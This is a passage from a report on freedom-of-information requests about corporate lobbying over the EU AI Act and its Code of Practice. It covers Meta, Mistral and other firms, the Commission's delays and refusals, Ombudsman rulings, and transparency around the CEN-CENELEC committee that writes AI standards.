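The German register can even fill a gap in the public record of lobbying in Brussels. It contains a 44-page paper in which Meta (2026) answered a Commission consultation on the "Digital Fitness Check", a review of the EU's digital laws. Meta wanted the EU to halt new digital legislation until it had reformed the existing rules, and to give all digital regulators a binding duty to promote innovation and growth. It blamed regulatory uncertainty for a delay of nearly 18 months in launching its AI assistant in the EU. The first page is dated 11 March 2026 and carries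 a Commission file number, Ares(2026)2665299, which researchers can quote when asking the Commission for related documents.

### Consultation responses and lists of participants

Meta was responding to a public consultation, and the Commission often publishes the responses it receives. Before drafting of the Code began, the Commission held a consultation on general-purpose AI that closed on 18 September 2024. It warned respondents that it might publish their contributions, but two academics still had to request them in January 2025.

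Veale, a law professor at University College London, requested *All responses to the consultation on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI*. After a first reply from DG CONNECT, he narrowed his request to 15 documents, including 11 from public authorities and any contribution from the trade association DigitalEurope. DG CONNECT sent responses but left out the Word files that respondents had attached to at least eight of them. The consultation had invited people to answer in such files, so in many cases, as Veale pointed out, the attachment was the entire response. He applied for a review in September 2025. DG CONNECT then opened a second case and missed its extended deadline of 22 December.

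*Consultation on 'Trustworthy General-Purpose AI'* describes a nearly identical request that Gorwa sent from the WZB research centre in Berlin, with more success. He limited it to the 22 responses from providers of general-purpose models, and argued that the Commission didn't need to consult the companies because they had already accepted that their responses might be published. After two reminders he received 19 files, in batches of five and fourteen. DG CONNECT had either combined some of the responses or not released all 22.

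The names of the people who took part in drafting the Code were also hard to get. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers Council asked for a full list of participants to find allies. When she did not receive one, she wrote down the names she saw on screen during video meetings and looked them up afterwards.

In December 2025, Mateus Carvalho, a researcher using AsktheEU.org, requested lists of the organisations and experts involved, minutes and written feedback. DG CONNECT found a list of organisations, a list of all participants, minutes of five workshops, 427 documents from the 2024 consultation and almost 1,000 feedback forms on the drafts. It asked him to choose 15 documents. Carvalho objected that the limit had no basis in EU law and was too narrow for his research, but offered to give up the two lists if he could have the workshop minutes.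 DG CONNECT eventually sent him 17 files in three batches. His request at least established that the list Pfister Fetz had wanted exists.

### Mistral

Mistral, a French company founded only in 2023, had an outsized role in the final negotiations. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that its representatives met Roberto Viola little more than two months after the company was founded. Its main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, later told Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable" for the company. The German start-up Aleph Alpha lobbied its own government in similar terms, insisting in papers obtained by LobbyControl that the law should regulate uses of AI and not the models.

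In late February 2024, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral. EU officials said they would look into it (Fortune, *Microsoft’s tie-up with French startup Mistral AI is getting antitrust review*, 2024), and Green MEPs asked whether Mistral had been lobbying on Microsoft's behalf. On 1 March, Mistral discussed the AI Act with Werner Stengg, then in Margrethe Vestager's cabinet.

*Meeting between Werner Stengg and Mistral AI on the AI Act* (Verheecke, 2024) is a request for all documents on that meeting, filed four days after it took place. The Commission registered the request as case 2024/1240 the same day, with a deadline of 26 March, and answered without asking for an extension. It granted partial access to two documents, the minutes and the email accepting Mistral's request for a meeting. The procedure worked as it should, and it probably helped that Verheecke asked about one recent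 meeting with one official.

A Bloomberg reporter's request supports that explanation. In *Infineon / Mistral AI Meetings*, Stolton (2024) asked for the same Mistral documents three days after Verheecke, and also for documents on a meeting between Vestager and the chipmaker Infineon. The Commission extended his deadline to 24 April and then sent him the same two Mistral files, along with two on Infineon.

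By 1 March, however, negotiators had already agreed on the Act and Parliament was about to approve it. Minutes from that date therefore cannot show what Mistral asked for while the rules on foundation models were still being negotiated.

To find out more about that period, Verheecke requested a list of Mistral's meetings with DG CONNECT, which she received after one extension (*List of meetings with Mistral AI*). She also asked Belgium's representation to the EU about a meeting with Mistral on 15 November 2023, three weeks before the final deal and shortly before Belgium took over the chair of the Council (*Meeting with Mistral AI on 15th November 2023*). Belgian law governs that request, and AsktheEU.org marks the reply as long overdue. Requests to national governments can therefore work very well, as in Sweden, or produce nothing.

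Mistral now also appears in the German lobby register. In Lobbyregister's *Nationale Umsetzung AI Act* (2026), it says it wants Germany to apply the AI Act in a way that favours innovation and keeps bureaucracy low. The responsible German ministry had announced much the same aim in 2024.

The Commission's rules on publishing minutes have made requests like Verheecke's less necessary. Mensch met Commissioner Teresa Ribera on 24 February 2026, and three days later Comte and Crofts (2026) could report from a published record that he had stressed the importance of "sufficient electricity" and "quality data" for competition in AI. Requests still produce documents that these rules do not cover. In November 2025, Clément Pouré asked about three of Mistral's meetings with Commissioners and their staff. Different departments handled the parts of his request and extended their deadlines to January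 2026. One then released the briefing officials had prepared for Commissioner Michael McGrath's meeting with the company.

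## When and why has the Commission delayed, redacted or refused?

A late reply can keep lobbying papers out of a political debate as effectively as a refusal. On 25 May 2023, Vranken asked DG CONNECT for all documents on AI Act meetings between three of its units and outside organisations, and for all their correspondence, going back to 1 January. The Commission registered the request as case 2023/3057, and most of the final negotiations on the Act took place while he waited.

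| Date in 2023 | Vranken's request | The AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May | He files it, and a reply is due by 16 June | Parliament is preparing its position |
| 16 June | DG CONNECT extends its deadline to 7 July | Parliament voted on its position two days earlier |
| 10 July | DG CONNECT apologises and promises a reply soon | Talks on the final text are under way |
| 27 September | He files a confirmatory application | Google has asked governments to cover only "the most capable" models |
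| 18 October | The Secretariat-General extends its deadline to 10 November | The press has just reported plans for a special tier of very capable models |
| 10 November | The deadline passes without a reply | A political agreement is about four weeks away |

DG CONNECT had some reason to need extra time, because the request covered nearly five months of emails and meetings at units working on the Act and probably required consulting many companies. DG CONNECT asked Vranken to narrow the request, but he specified only that he meant "external" stakeholders, which can't have narrowed it much.

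Vranken also suggested limiting the delay by sending him documents in batches as officials cleared them. DG CONNECT later did this for Gorwa's request about the general-purpose AI consultation, but Vranken had received nothing by 10 November, 24 weeks after he applied. He wrote that it had not answered his reminders of 24 August and 13 September. It eventually sent him 16 attachments. The same November deadline was also missed for Da Silva's request for OpenAI records.

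### Criticism from the Ombudsman and Parliament

In his confirmatory application, Vranken pointed out that the European Ombudsman had found in March 2023 that significant delays in handling access requests were maladministration. The Ombudsman had issued a special report on the problem six days before Vranken filed the application. According to the European Parliament, the Ombudsman's inquiry found systemic delays, particularly with confirmatory applications, and found that too few resources and poor communication had discouraged people from using their right of access.

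Parliament unanimously backed the special report in March 2024, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU transparency complaints spike as Ombudsman warns of document delays*. A year later, nearly a hundred journalists complained to Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič about "systemic" slowness and exceptions being applied too broadly, according to Agence Europe's *Approximately one hundred journalists criticise excessively slow procedures* (2025).

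In a March 2026 resolution, the European Parliament regretted that the Commission had still not fully carried out the Ombudsman's recommendations on deadlines. It cited a review that found the Commission had missed the legal time limit in 85% of cases and had been more than 60 working days late in 60%. These figures probably come from the Ombudsman's inquiry. If so, they mainly describe confirmatory applications and are weaker evidence of how quickly the Commission answers ordinary requests.

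Parliament voted 602 to 9, with 8 abstentions, to call for a revision of the access rules, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls for “ambitious” revision of rules on access to documents* (2026). Regulation 1049/2001 sets no penalty for a late reply. Parliament wants a new version that includes sanctions, but the Commission would have to propose it. In October 2025, the Commission formally withdrew its two earlier proposals to revise the law, from 2008 and 2011, because it saw no prospect of agreement.

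### International relations

The Commission both delayed and refused access in a case about its trade department, which advised on the AI Act but was not in charge of it. In April 2023, a non-governmental organisation asked the department for every document about the Act that the department had sent or received since April 2021. The organisation got no answer and filed a confirmatory application in June. It still had no answer in August, when it complained to the Ombudsman.

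The Commission replied on 28 August, after the Ombudsman intervened. It had identified 14 documents, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give full public access*. It released three in full and seven with personal data blacked out. It withheld two entirely and parts of two others, mainly to protect the EU's international relations.

The Commission explained that the EU was negotiating rules on e-commerce with other members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), and on digital trade with individual countries. It said disclosure would reveal considerations that the other side could use. This is a more serious reason than those it usually gave for withholding papers on AI. For example, if an official had written that part of the Act might conflict with a trade commitment, another government could have quoted that against the EU.

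The complainant objected that the public should know whether the EU was putting trade talks ahead of its own lawmaking. This argument was good politically but had little legal force, because the exception for international relations applies even when there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The complainant also argued that the Commission had not properly justified its refusal. The Commission answered that it could not give more detail without revealing the documents' contents.

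An applicant cannot test that answer, but the Ombudsman's staff can read the withheld papers. They opened an inquiry, case 318/2024/TM, in February 2024, inspected the four documents and met Commission officials. The officials mentioned talks with Japan on data flows as well as the WTO negotiations. They then said the Commission would release more, because the AI Act had been adopted and some of the trade talks had ended. In September 2024, the complainant received wider but still partial access to all four documents and was broadly satisfied.

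The Ombudsman closed the case as settled on 5 November 2024, having found "no manifest error" in the Commission's use of the exception. This test is lenient because EU institutions have wide discretion to decide what would harm international relations. The Ombudsman looks for obvious mistakes rather than deciding the matter afresh. She did not rule separately on whether the Commission had been right to withhold more in August 2023. The decision also does not identify who wrote the four documents, so they may not have been lobbying papers.

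The documents became safer to release as time passed, but also less useful. The complainant wanted to know how trade policy was affecting a law under negotiation, and found out more only 17 months later, when the law was already in force.

When the trade department finally sent its first reply in August 2023, the Commission closed the complainant's pending confirmatory application, although nobody had yet reviewed the redactions. In Vranken's case too, DG CONNECT, not the Secretariat-General team that handles reviews, sent the 16 attachments. This practice may help explain why the Commission issued only 305 replies to confirmatory applications in 2024, when it received 641.

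### Commercial interests

The Commission's case was much weaker when it refused to release letters from Meta, Google and Amazon to Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner for technology. The Irish Times describes its request for the letters in *The European Commission does not want you to read this article*. Roberto Viola of DG CONNECT rejected the request on 6 May 2025, writing that the letters contained information about the companies' positions and views, and that releasing them could "undermine their commercial interests".

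The newspaper appealed and received the letters about a year after its original request. In an email of 20 December 2024, Nick Clegg, then Meta's top lobbyist, complained of a "growing disconnect" between European leaders' economic hopes for AI and the slow approach of EU regulators. He wrote that their delays meant Europeans got AI technology "much later than others".

Kent Walker of Google mentioned that the company had invested more than €4.5 billion in a data centre in Finland, Virkkunen's home country, and wanted to discuss two other EU digital laws with her. A letter sent on behalf of Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expressed hope of contributing to the EU's competitiveness and "AI development".

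None of the lines that The Irish Times quotes contains a trade secret or anything a competitor could exploit, though a company can have good reasons to keep some of what it tells officials confidential, such as details of its training infrastructure. Viola's reasoning would cover almost any lobbying letter, since such letters are meant to tell officials a company's positions and views. Clegg's email would have been most useful to other participants in the Code during the drafting, but the Code was finished by the time the newspaper received the email.

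A Commission spokesman told The Irish Times that the institution upheld the highest standards of transparency, received about 700 access requests a year and released documents in nearly 80% of cases. The figure of 700 is about ten times too low. The Parliament's count of 6,938 initial requests in 2024 comes from the Commission's own annual report *on the application in 2024 of Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2025).

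Someone may have dropped a zero. The spokesman could instead have meant confirmatory applications, which numbered fairly close to 700 in 2024, but their success rate that year was only 60%. The figure of nearly 80% therefore more likely refers to initial requests and presumably counts partial access as a release.

### Looking for fuller notes of meetings

In May 2025, Hoedeman of Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for any fuller notes of four meetings whose published minutes were only 21 to 39 words long (*Comprehensive notes from recent meetings with industry lobbyists*, 2025). The meetings were with business and oil industry groups, mostly about simplifying EU rules, and none was listed as about AI.

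The Commission's industry department missed the 19 June deadline for answering Hoedeman's request about only four meetings, and the Secretariat-General then missed its own extended deadline of 25 August. A month later, Hoedeman threatened to complain to the Ombudsman if he had no proper response by 2 October. The Secretariat-General eventually sent him five attachments, but he has not recorded on AsktheEU.org whether they included fuller notes.

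On the same day, Hoedeman filed a larger request that did involve AI. He asked the Commission's justice department about 17 meetings that the cabinet of Commissioner Michael McGrath had held with technology and media companies and their associations. Three of the meetings, with IBM, Microsoft and the trade association DigitalEurope, had AI among their listed topics. He asked for everything except the summary minutes already published.

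The justice department missed its extended deadline of 9 July, blaming "internal discussions", and the Secretariat-General missed another on 20 November. The 19 files released later are mostly emails and attachments, along with two briefings for meetings with Apple and DigitalEurope. Eighteen have "Redacted" in their names, and none is labelled as notes or minutes. Officials may not have written fuller notes, in which case the published summaries are the only official account of what the companies said.

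The files also suggest that some of the emails could easily have been lost under the Commission's six-month rule for unregistered emails. The Commission numbers documents in sequence through the year as it registers them, and five of the emails have higher numbers than a letter it sent on 28 August 2025. Officials therefore registered them at least three months after Hoedeman's request, and perhaps only because of it.

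Phone messages can disappear much sooner. In a trade case, the Commission left a request for a disappearing Signal message unanswered for 15 months. The European Ombudsman found maladministration in the case in its June 2026 *Recommendation on how the European Commission dealt with a request*.

### The bodies that write AI standards

When Corporate Europe Observatory asked about the drafting of technical standards for the AI Act, the Commission gave a different reason, saying that another organisation held the records.

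The Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, and "harmonised standards" are meant to turn these into technical specifications. Once the Commission has assessed a standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following the standard complies with the requirements it covers. These standards can therefore matter as much to a company as the wording of the Act.

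Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting the standards for the AI Act through a joint committee called JTC 21. Euronews reported that Corporate Europe Observatory had counted four committee members each from Microsoft and IBM, at least three from Google and two from Amazon. Civil society made up 9% of the committee.

On 12 May 2025, the group requested the affiliations of the committee's experts, and the agendas and minutes of one of the committee's working groups. DG CONNECT answered on 28 August that it did not receive the agendas and minutes "directly" and held nothing that showed the experts' affiliations. The group did not ask for a review. It had already complained to the Ombudsman in July, arguing that the Commission should make the process as open as that of its own expert groups.

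The European Commission defended its position in its reply to the Ombudsman's inquiry. The committee's documents are on an online platform that CEN and CENELEC control. For each expert, the platform names only the national standards body that appointed them, not their employer. The code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal who else took part, or whom they work for, when using information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes.

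The Commission's position on the affiliations is sound, because Regulation 1049/2001 does not oblige an institution to obtain information it doesn't have. Its position on the committee's work is harder to accept. The same reply states that seven Commission officials are registered with the committee as observers and that five from unit A2 can open the committee's folders. About a dozen officials reviewed every draft standard in February 2025, yet the Commission maintains that three months later it held no documents about the committee's "ongoing work". This makes sense only if documents that officials can read on someone else's platform do not count as documents the Commission holds.

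The Commission argued that it would have had to refuse access in any case, because publishing preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The two bodies own the copyright in their standards, which their members sell. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest required the disclosure of harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission pointed out that a draft has no legal effect until it is approved and cited in the Official Journal. No standard for the AI Act had reached that stage when the Commission replied.

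This is a reasonable argument for withholding drafts, since few people would buy a standard they could read for free. It is much less convincing for an agenda or a list of employers, which nobody would buy. The Commission also went too far when it concluded from the ruling that there "cannot" be an overriding public interest in preparatory papers. The Court had not taken a position on such papers, as the European Ombudsman noted in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of 30 April 2026.

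The Commission also disputed that industry dominated the committee. It cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. This does not necessarily contradict Corporate Europe Observatory's figure of 9%, which covers civil society alone. The survey's result depends partly on who counts as independent. Consultants might, which is why the Observatory wanted them to disclose their clients. The Commission added that standards need technical expertise from industry, and that anyone can comment on the drafts during a public enquiry.

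The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them and that it is working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make the bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

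The suggestions do not bind the Commission, and CEN and CENELEC follow their own confidentiality rules. However, the Commission writes the formal requests under which they develop standards, and its request for the AI Act already obliges them to report to it every six months on how they have involved different interests. Anyone entitled to use Regulation 1049/2001 can therefore ask the Commission for these reports.
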